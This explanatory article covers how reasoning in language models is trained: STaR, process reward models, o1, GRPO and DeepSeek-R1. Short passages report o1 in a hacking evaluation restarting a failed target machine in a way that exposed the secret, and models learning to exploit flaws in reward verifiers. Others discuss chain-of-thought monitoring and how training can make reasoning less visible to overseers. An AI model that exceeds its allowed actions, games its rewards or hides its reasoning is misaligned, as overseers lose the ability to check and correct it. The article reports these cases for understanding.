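
A model fine-tuned on GSM8K learns to solve one kind of problem. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each phrased as a request. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2024, first released in 2022), Chung and colleagues tuned PaLM 540B on 1,800 tasks, with reasoning steps in some of the training answers, and raised its average score by 9.4%.

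According to the Prompt Engineering Guide's summary of *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, a model tuned on both step-by-step and direct-answer data beat models tuned on only one kind, whether or not the test called for steps. *The Flan Collection*, which analyzed the same tuning data, similarly found that mixing prompts with no examples, with a few examples and with written steps improved results by 2% or more in every setting.

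Tuning on steps also made the model respond to "let's think step by step" on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. It generally did better there with this sentence than the original PaLM did. This fits the suspicion that the sentence worked for Kojima and colleagues partly because the model they used had already been tuned.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, found that the sentence no longer helped ChatGPT with arithmetic problems, although it still helped with other kinds of reasoning. ChatGPT often wrote out steps for arithmetic without being told to, and usually scored highest without the instruction. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, but the most likely explanation is that it included many arithmetic problems with written steps. If ChatGPT had learned a general habit of reasoning before answering,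 the sentence should have become unnecessary on the other tasks too.

### What written solutions leave out

Writing solutions takes a lot of human work. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared how much human-written text two training methods need for each GSM8K question. One method needs only a final answer of one to four tokens, while the other needs a full solution of hundreds of tokens. Harder problems also need writers who can solve them.

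Finished solutions also leave out much of the work. In one AQuA problem, two trains pass a man on a platform, and the solution assigns variables to the two speeds, sets up an equation and simplifies it to the ratio 3/2. If the author first tried another equation, or checked the result afterwards, the text doesn't show it. A few solutions do show a failed attempt. In one, the author tests the answer options in turn and rejects the first before moving on to the second, but the failed attempt appears only because testing the options is the easiest way to solve the problem.

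A model trained only on clean solutions gets few examples of what a writer does after noticing a mistake, so when it makes one, it will most likely continue as if the step were correct. Cobbe and colleagues observed that once a solution went wrong, it quickly became impossible to recover, because the model had no way to correct its own errors. Parascandolo had blamed a similar gap in the training text for the fragility of GPT-3's reasoning chains.

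### Grading every step

People can also grade solutions that a model has written. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people grade each step separately. A model built on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, the set of school competition problems, with one step per line. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

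The resulting training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems included most of MATH's test set, and the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues held back became MATH-500.

They used the labels to train a process reward model, a verifier that estimates after each step how likely that step is to be correct. A solution's score is the product of these estimates. If its three steps receive 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30 (invented numbers), the solution scores 0.28, and the error is probably in the third step. An outcome reward model, like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, learns only from whether the final answer was right. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so such a model learns very little from the label "wrong".

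Labelling was expensive, so the team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. Each of these therefore contained at least one error that the reward model had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

With up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem to choose from, the process reward model picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of the 500 problems. Outcome reward models and majority voting did worse, and the gap grew with the number of samples. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome labels at about 8%. The process reward model also did better on recent exam questions that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in pretraining:

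| Share of questions answered correctly, best of 100 samples | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (school competitions) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times as large as the process reward model's and hadn't been selected for convincing errors. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of people to label them. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Using the large model to label whole solutions also worked better than checking only the final answer, because it could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

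Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had earlier found little difference between step labels and outcome labels on GSM8K, but they had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In Lightman and colleagues' small experiments, a few step labels likewise worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels gained an advantage as their number grew.

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual replacement. A program samples many continuations from a step and rates the step by how many reach the correct answer. This method needs no human judge, and its step labels again depend on final answers.

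### STaR, or training on the model's own chains

Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward model and left the model that wrote the solutions alone. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had trained the writing model itself, on its own chains of thought. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with final answers. It works like this:

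1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a chain and an answer for each question.
2. Keep the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and have it write another chain. If the chain ends in that answer, keep it and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the chains kept in this round.
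5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model until accuracy stops rising.

Here is one round with invented numbers, for a training set of 1,000 questions:

| | Questions tried | Correct answer reached | Of those, faulty chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a hint | 1,000 | 300 | 30 |
| With the answer as a hint | 700 | 200 | 60 |
| Chains in the training set | | 500 | 90 |

The model is then fine-tuned on 500 chains as if it had written all of them unaided. If it now solves 450 questions without a hint, at least 150 of these are questions it couldn't solve before, and its chains for them go into the next training set. The 500 questions it failed even with a hint contributed no chains in the first round, but the model gets another try at those it still can't solve. The filtering program has no access to the last column of the table.

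Without hints, a question that the model always gets wrong never enters the training data. When Zelikman and colleagues taught a model addition without hints, it had to get good at sums of one length before it improved on the next. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA (CSQA), it scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 72.5% with STaR. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large, fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and hints yielded reasoning chains for just 0.5% of the training questions.

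The low score was due more to the model than to the method. Uesato and colleagues used the same filter, without hints, on a model with 70 billion parameters. They started from five worked examples in the prompt and took a majority vote over 96 samples. The prompted model answered 41.5% of the GSM8K test questions incorrectly. Training on its own filtered chains reduced the error rate to 23.5%, while training on the human-written solutions instead reduced it to 22.3%. Using five worked examples and about 7,000 final answers therefore worked nearly as well as using 7,000 full solutions.

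STaR depends on the base model to produce enough correct chains to start from. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get GPT-2, a smaller and older model, to improve even at addition because it produced too few. STaR also didn't restore what the written solutions leave out. On GSM8K, GPT-J's chains took the same number of calculation steps as the human solutions in 53 to 57% of cases, and usually fewer in the others. Filtering by answer would also keep a chain with a false start and a correction, but only if the model wrote one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) starts from STaR and extends it to chains that include strategies for approaching a problem.

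### How filtering follows the expected reward

Keeping the correct chains and training on them looks like a way of cleaning data, but it is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Let the reward R be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The expected reward on a question x is then the probability that the model answers correctly:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{z,a} p(z,a \mid x)\, R(a)$$

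To improve the model, a training program needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The parameters affect p but not R, and calculus gives ∇p = p ∇ log p. Substituting this into the sum turns it back into an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla J(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \,\nabla \log p(z,a \mid x)\right]$$

The term ∇ log p(z,a|x) is the direction that makes one chain and its answer more likely. It drops out when the answer is wrong, because R is 0. When the answer is correct, R is 1 and the term is the same one that supervised fine-tuning computes for a chain in its training data. In the invented round, the gradient estimate is the sum of these terms over the 300 correct chains, divided by 1,000. Fine-tuning on the same 300 chains divides the sum by 300 instead, so its first update is in the same direction but larger.

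Zelikman and colleagues give this derivation and note where STaR departs from it. STaR takes the model's most probable chain instead of a random sample, and it reuses the same chains for many updates, although the model changes after the first. The chains written with hints also come from a different distribution, because the prompt included the answer.

The number of correct chains kept per question also matters. If a developer samples 100 chains per question and keeps all the correct ones, a question that the model solves 90 times has 90 times as much influence as one it solves once. In the version that started from a model fine-tuned on human solutions, Uesato and colleagues kept one correct chain per question. This gives every solved question the same weight and approximately follows the gradient of log p(a|x), the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer, rather than the gradient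 of the expected reward.

Either way, a wrong chain has no direct effect on training. Later methods such as GRPO also lower the probability of chains that score below average. Nye and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to use a scratchpad without any written steps to learn from, by rewarding correct answers and giving less reward for longer scratchpads.

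### Right answers from wrong chains

The reward depends only on the answer a, not on the chain z, so a faulty chain with a correct answer counts as much as a sound one. Suppose that on some question a model reaches the right answer through a sound chain 20% of the time and through a faulty chain 10% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. The filter removes the wrong answers, which leaves two sound chains for every faulty one. If fine-tuning reproduces this mixture exactly, the model always answers the question correctly, but it reaches the right answer through a faulty chain a third of the time, up from a tenth.

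Uesato and colleagues give an example they picked for being bad. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly finds that he uses 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and gets 12, the correct answer.

Bad chains are more likely to pass the filter by luck when there are few possible answers. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a fifth of random guesses pass. Zelikman and colleagues found CommonsenseQA chains that merely restated the question and chose an option, asserting that it fitted. They expected yes-or-no questions to be worse, and had no method for removing the bad chains. Sampling more varied chains to solve more questions made the problem worse. It also made the scratchpads degenerate into meaningless text, and the model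 stopped improving.

To measure the effect, Uesato and colleagues had people check the steps of 200 correctly answered GSM8K problems for each model. The model trained on its own filtered chains made a mistake in 19.8% of them, and the model trained on human solutions in 11.4%, although their final answers were almost equally accurate. The raters often disagreed. The figures are 7.9% and 4.8% if only mistakes that both raters saw are counted, and 31.7% and 18.0% if mistakes that either rater saw are counted. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the model trained on human solutions had the lower rate in each case. Applying the filter to the model already trained on human solutions lowered its rate of wrong answers from 22.3% to 20.2% but made no significant difference to the rate of mistakes in its steps.

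Using an outcome reward model to choose the training chains more than halved the rate of faulty reasoning among models that started from five worked examples. The model trained on filtered chains had faulty steps in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 5.5% when the reward model chose the chains. In both cases, an outcome reward model also selected the final answer. The reward model was not trained on step labels, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can learn to work out the whole answer internally. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer.

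Filtering has other drawbacks. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that STaR often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right. Filtering also discards every failed attempt. V-STaR, a successor to STaR, uses the failures to train a verifier, and according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) this raised accuracy on mathematics and programming tests by 4 to 17%.

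A learned verifier makes errors, however, and a system that searches hard enough for a high score will find them. Cobbe and colleagues saw this even without further training the model that wrote the solutions. Their results improved with up to about 400 samples per problem and then got worse, apparently because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly. Training a model directly on a verifier's scores increases this risk, and *VeriGate* (2026) still warns that models trained on the scores of process reward models can learn to exploit their flaws without reasoning any better.

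## Rewarding the model's own chains: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

STaR trained a small model on its own correct chains in successive rounds and discarded the rest. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. The company announced the model on 12 September 2024 and has not published the method. DeepSeek published its method when it released R1 in January 2025, so detailed public knowledge of such training comes from R1 and the open models that followed.

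### What OpenAI has said about o1

OpenAI wrote in the announcement that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. The model learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. OpenAI called the process "highly data-efficient", which is ambiguous, because a training run that needs few questions can still use an enormous number of sampled chains. The company didn't disclose the training tasks, the size of the run, or how it judged the answers.

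OpenAI did show some chains from o1-preview, the early version it released that day. In one, the model is given a coded line and its meaning, "Think step by step", and has to decode another line. It counts letters, considers anagrams, tries swapping one letter for another, and drops each idea when it fails. Eventually it finds that each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them. The coded text begins with "oy", which stands for t, because o is the 15th letter, y is the 25th and t is the 20th. Ahmed El-Kishky, who presented the example at the OpenAI talk in October 2024, doubted that he could have solved it himself. The chain includes the failed attempts and the decisions to abandon them, which the written solutions in AQuA and GSM8K mostly left out.

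At the same talk, Parascandolo presented reinforcement learning as the solution to the shortage of written inner monologues, because the model would develop its own way of reasoning.

Three other members of the team described the work on a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman, the first author of the work on grading every step, had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. The company had built several special-purpose systems for mathematics, but a model trained with the new method outscored all of them. When this model got stuck, it would write something like "Wait, this is wrong" in its chain and step back, which Lightman had not expected from a model that just predicts one token after another.

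Brown said the team had discussed at length how to produce backtracking and self-correction. As a baseline, they tried letting the model think for longer, and both appeared almost by themselves. If that's accurate, OpenAI didn't have to reward backtracking separately. But Brown didn't explain how they got the model to think for longer. A reward can only strengthen something the model already writes now and then, and a base model is trained on plenty of text in which people correct themselves, even if few of them wrote down a whole train of thought.

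Brown's own comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also gives examples a role. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then through reinforcement learning. Some researchers came to regard the human data as an impurity, especially after AlphaZero learned without it and did better. Brown thought this preference had led many of them to overlook what training on huge amounts of text could do. He saw o1 as evidence that reinforcement learning is powerful when combined with such training.

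OpenAI doesn't show users o1's raw chains, only a summary written by a model. It cited competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons. Developers might one day want to read the chain for signs that the model is manipulating the user. OpenAI argued that this would work only if the chain showed the model's thoughts unaltered, so the company couldn't train the chain to comply with its policies or to please users.

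### o1's scores and thinking time

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model, on the 2024 AIME:

| | One sample | Majority vote of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The text of OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's average as 12%, which differs from the figure in the table, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The difference is small compared with the gap between the two models. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per problem and used a learned scoring function to rank them, o1 reached 93%.

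Voting among 64 of GPT-4o's answers raised its score by about four points, still far below the score of a single answer from o1, so o1's advantage doesn't come from having more attempts. But the comparison didn't equalize computation. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting and didn't report how long the chains were.

Two graphs in the announcement show o1's AIME accuracy rising smoothly, one as reinforcement learning increases and the other as the model spends more time thinking. Both plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplies the computation by the same factor. If each doubling of thinking time added five points (an invented figure), going from 50% to 70% would take four doublings, or 16 times as much thinking. Parascandolo said that earlier models gained little from extra time, and that GPT-2 with months to think would solve roughly what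 it could solve in milliseconds.

Longer thinking also slows training, because a reward for the final answer arrives only when the chain is finished. A developer who wants a model to think for a year would have to wait a year for each training attempt. The o1 team gave this as one of many reasons why long thinking is hard to scale.

OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which has six problems. The model wrote many programs for each problem, and a selection procedure picked 50 to submit. The model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. Submitting programs at random would have scored only 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal. It could therefore write much better programs than its official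 score reflects, but it couldn't reliably identify them, which is the same gap as the one between pass@1 and pass@k.

The gains were uneven across subjects. In blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. El-Kishky named personal writing and text editing as areas where reasoning either didn't help or hurt slightly. Brown's explanation is that long thinking helps when a correct solution is easier to recognise than to find, as in a Sudoku. Such problems are also the easiest to reward automatically, so the pattern could equally reflect what OpenAI trained on.

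### How much of o1 came from its data

Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, said that o1 used "a completely new optimization algorithm" and a new training dataset tailored to it (*OpenAI releases o1, its first model with ‘reasoning’ abilities*).

At the OpenAI talk, a listener asked whether changes in the training data could explain any of the improvement. Parascandolo said no, and added that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm. His comment implies that the algorithm was necessary, but it only partly answers the question because he didn't say how well the algorithm would have worked on the old data.

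Hongyu Ren's account of o1-mini, a smaller model in the series, suggests that data did matter. OpenAI gave reasoning data more weight in o1-mini's pretraining, then trained it with the same reinforcement learning process as o1. It came close to o1 on AIME at a much lower cost, but had less general knowledge, such as historical dates. Because OpenAI changed the model's size and its pretraining data together, and published no version of o1-mini with ordinary pretraining data, outsiders can't tell how much the extra weight on reasoning data contributed.

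OpenAI staff have also compared chains that people write with chains that the model writes. The narrator of *o1*, a YouTube commentary from the days after the release, plays a clip from the company and takes its message to be that training on the model's own chains works better. The narrator's summary is that training on thousands of human examples works but doesn't scale well. The claim comes without figures. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found the two kinds of training almost equal on GSM8K, with human solutions slightly ahead. If the claim is right for o1, the most likely reasons are that a model can supply far more chains than people can, and that it writes out the detours that people omit.

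### Reconstructions by outsiders

Because OpenAI withheld the details, outside accounts of how o1 works are hypotheses. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, published a detailed one soon after the release in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. He guessed that o1 searches while it answers. At each step, the same network would write several candidate continuations and rate them, and the model would continue from the best.

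Lambert had two main reasons. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, which seemed high if the model wrote just one chain, since it was probably no larger than GPT-4o. Earlier models had also tended to stick with an error once they made it, so he thought that to recover, a model would need something to grade its steps. He also supposed that more than a year earlier, OpenAI had paid skilled annotators to write complicated reasoning paths, perhaps several for the same problem. A few thousand of these might be enough to start the training.

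The video *o1* proposes a method closer to STaR: sample many varied chains, grade them, and fine-tune on those that reach the right answer. It also argues, based on Lightman and colleagues' paper, that OpenAI probably graded individual steps as well.

Later that year, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Lambert examined the opposite possibility, that models like o1 relied on large-scale reinforcement learning alone, with no rewards for intermediate steps. This fits better with Brown's story of a simple baseline that worked, and with an OpenAI representative's statement, which Lambert had already reported, that o1 is a model and not a system. DeepSeek's results soon made it even more plausible by showing that rewards for the outcome can be enough, though they don't show that OpenAI trained o1 that way.

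### How GRPO scores a group of answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which it had developed earlier for a model specialised in mathematics. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, a program gives each one a reward, and the training compares every response with the others in its group. If the rewards in the group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, response i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

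$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two positive and six negative advantages add up to zero.

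STaR's filter would have kept the two correct chains and ignored the rest. GRPO learns from all eight, and it adjusts the size of the push to the difficulty of the question:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

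When all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is then zero, and programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Like STaR without hints, GRPO therefore can't make use of questions that the model never solves.

Subtracting the mean doesn't change the direction of training on average. Take the gradient of the expected reward, E[R ∇ log p], and subtract a fixed number b from every reward:

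$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,\nabla\log p] = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log p] - b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p] = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log p]$$

The term with b vanishes because probabilities always add up to 1, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The group mean isn't quite a fixed number, since each response contributes an eighth of it. This shrinks the expected gradient by an eighth without changing its direction. Subtracting the mean reduces the noise in the gradient from one group to the next.

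Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as one of the method's biases, because the advantages grow when the rewards in a group hardly vary. Without the division, a lone success among eight would get an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a success on a question the model solves half the time. With the division, the figures are 2.65 and 1. GRPO thus heavily rewards a rare success on a hard question, and penalises a rare failure on an easy one just as heavily.

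The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each response's reward with a prediction from a critic, a second network that is typically about as large as the language model itself. *SmartSnap* (2025) describes the compute and memory saved by dropping the critic as the main attraction of GRPO. However, GRPO needs many samples per question, because it can judge a response only against other responses to the same question.

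*SVoT* (2026), which uses GRPO to train spatial reasoning, writes out the full quantity that the training maximises for each question:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta D\right]$$

Here G is the number of responses in the group, nᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ is the probability that the updated model gives to a token divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. The ρ with a bar is the same ratio clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The clipping limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. If ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10, clipping removes any incentive to raise it above 0.12 in a correct response or lower it below 0.08 in a wrong one. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself, and β sets how strongly.

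GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a chain makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. This is crude, but it means that training doesn't weed out chains with false starts as long as they reach the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version with a reward for each step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps after it.

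Dividing by nᵢ spreads the −0.58 for a wrong response over all its tokens, so a long wrong response is penalized less per token than a short one. Each token gets −0.0058 in a response of 100 tokens and −0.00058 in one of 1,000. Some of the growth in chain length under GRPO may come from this rather than from better reasoning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek wanted to know whether a model could learn to reason from reward alone. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) retraces the project as a case study. The company's earlier reinforcement learning had started from models already fine-tuned on mathematics, and its report says that such supervised data takes a lot of time to gather. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

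The prompt template required the reasoning first and then the answer, each between its own markers. Fixed rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. A response that satisfied both rules got the full reward, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

Rules of this kind avoid a weakness of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, which a large enough pool of solutions could fool. A program that compares 1,692 with the reference answer ignores the working, however convincing it looks. But it also doesn't restrict how the model reaches the answer. OpenAI saw how far a model can take that freedom when it tested o1 on a hacking exercise, though this was in an evaluation and not in training. The computer that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. After trying to repair it, o1 started a new copy in a way that revealed the secret text.

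*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the R1 models reason, calls R1-Zero's results on standard tests impressive. So a sufficiently capable base model doesn't need fine-tuning on worked examples before a reward can improve its reasoning. Unlike GPT-2 in Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, V3-Base evidently produced enough correct chains to start from. But the "Zero" refers only to the lack of fine-tuning on worked examples. V3-Base had already been pretrained, so the experiment can't show how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from the reward and how much came from pretraining.

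R1-Zero's chains were hard to read, and it often mixed several languages in one response. Neither reward penalized this, so a chain that switched between English and Chinese still received the full reward if it ended with the correct answer between the right markers.

### What the starting examples added in R1

For R1 itself, DeepSeek put examples back in. The training had four stages:

| Stage | What the model learned from |
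|---|---|
| 1. Cold start | Supervised fine-tuning of V3-Base on thousands of long chains of thought |
| 2. Reinforcement learning for reasoning | GRPO as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
| 3. Second fine-tuning, again from V3-Base | About 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others |
| 4. Reinforcement learning for all uses | Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning |

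DeepSeek gave two reasons for the cold start, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. The first was readability. The second, which the company called potential, was that it saw better performance than R1-Zero's when people had designed the starting data. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds a third reason, that reinforcement learning straight from the base model was unstable at first.

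The readability claim is easy to believe, since supervised fine-tuning is good at teaching a format. The performance claim is harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* points out that the exact composition of the cold-start data and the data for the second stage are both unknown. If R1 was trained on different questions in that stage, we can't attribute the whole difference in performance to the starting chains.

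Some of these starting chains had themselves come from reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that the cold-start data included chains that R1-Zero had generated. It says DeepSeek filtered these chains and human annotators then corrected them, so the annotators could edit long chains of thought instead of writing them from scratch. The corrected chains became the examples for the next round of reinforcement learning.

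The third stage is close to STaR on a much larger scale. DeepSeek sampled responses, kept only the correct ones, and fine-tuned on them. As in STaR, it fine-tuned the original base model instead of the one it had just trained. The other 200,000 samples, taken from V3's fine-tuning data or generated by V3, were meant to keep the model good at writing, role-playing and other general tasks, which a reward for correct answers doesn't improve.

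DeepSeek dealt with the language mixing by measuring the share of words in the chain that belonged to the target language and using it as an additional reward. An invented group of four responses shows how this changes the training, assuming that the two rewards are simply added:

| Response | Answer reward | Language reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in English | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.30 |
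| Correct, 60% in English | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.56 |
| Wrong, all in English | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.56 |
| Wrong, 60% in English | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.30 |

With the answer reward alone, both correct responses would have had an advantage of +1. Now the one written entirely in English has more than twice the advantage of the one that mixes languages. Correctness still matters more than language, because the correct response that mixes languages scores higher than the wrong one that doesn't.

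This rewards how the chain reads, whether or not the words matter to the answer. OpenAI had said it would keep user preferences out of o1's chain so that the chain stayed useful for monitoring. DeepSeek put some pressure on the chain to make it legible. In the last stage of training, it also evaluated the whole response for harmful content, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*. If "whole response" includes the chain, this training rewarded the model for keeping harmful content out of its visible reasoning, but such content could still influence the model.

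### The recipe in later models

Developers of open models still use this order of training. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes one example, Ring-1T, which has a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active for any one token. Its developers, the Ling Team at Inclusion AI, fine-tuned a base model on long chains, ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and finished with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Ring-1T scored 93.4% on the 2025 AIME.

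Its fine-tuning stage is much larger than a cold start of a few thousand chains. The team collected and synthesised a large set of reasoning chains and trained the model on it three times. Of these chains, 46% were in mathematics, 26% in science and engineering, 20% in programming and 8% in other subjects. The learning rate fell a hundredfold, from 0.0002 in this stage to 0.000002 in the reinforcement learning stage, in line with the small updates that OLMo 2 1B received in its last stage.

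For each update, the team sampled eight responses to each of 480 questions, with up to 65,536 tokens per response. One update could therefore require about 250 million tokens. Waiting for the longest chains to finish would have left many processors idle, so the team limited the number of tokens generated per update. When generation reached the limit, they set unfinished chains aside for the updated model to continue. Several successive versions of the model may have written parts of the same chain.

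The team also had to change GRPO. Large training systems use one program to sample the responses and another to compute the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The mismatch is worse in Ring-1T because the model sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and a small numerical difference can change which parts are used. The Ling Team prove that under certain conditions the gap grows with each update. Their variant of GRPO, IcePop, ignores any token for which one program's probability is less than half or more than five times the other's.

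The questions used to train Ring-1T reflect some of what developers had learned about rewards by then. The team rewrote all multiple-choice questions in its science set as open questions, which makes a lucky guess far less likely to earn a reward. Lucky guesses had been a problem for STaR on CommonsenseQA. The team also selected science questions by pass rate, meaning how often a model solves them. This matters in GRPO because a question with a pass rate of 0 or 100% contributes nothing.

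Not every model needs a cold start. *R3S* (2026) trains small models to reason in languages other than English. One 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned from R1's chains, wrote poorly in the target languages, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on responses from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, keeping only those that were correct and in the right language. This made the wanted behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to reward it. Two small Qwen3 models that already wrote these languages better went straight to reinforcement learning.

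GRPO has spread beyond mathematics. *SVoT* applies it to spatial reasoning, and *SmartSnap* applies it to agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. *SmartSnap* rewards the whole sequence of actions instead of a single written answer.

In September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that improves its performance but makes it reveal less of its thinking. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique "recurrent depth", a term that normally refers to running the same layers several times before the model emits a token. A model with recurrent depth can do internally some of the serial work that an ordinary transformer has to do by writing tokens, so rewarding correct answers would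 also train reasoning steps that never appear in the chain of thought.

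## Putting reasoning text into pretraining data

The pretraining data behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero included text in which people or other models work through problems. Developers now add such text on purpose. It affects how well a base model reasons and whether the model starts working on a problem at all.

### Where the written steps come from

Textbooks contain worked examples, and people explain solutions to each other on forums. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use one such collection, OmniMATH, which has 4,428 competition problems with solutions from sites like the Art of Problem Solving wiki and forum. Web crawls also pick up model-written solutions that people have posted. DeepSeek has said that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so a developer can train on another model's work unintentionally.

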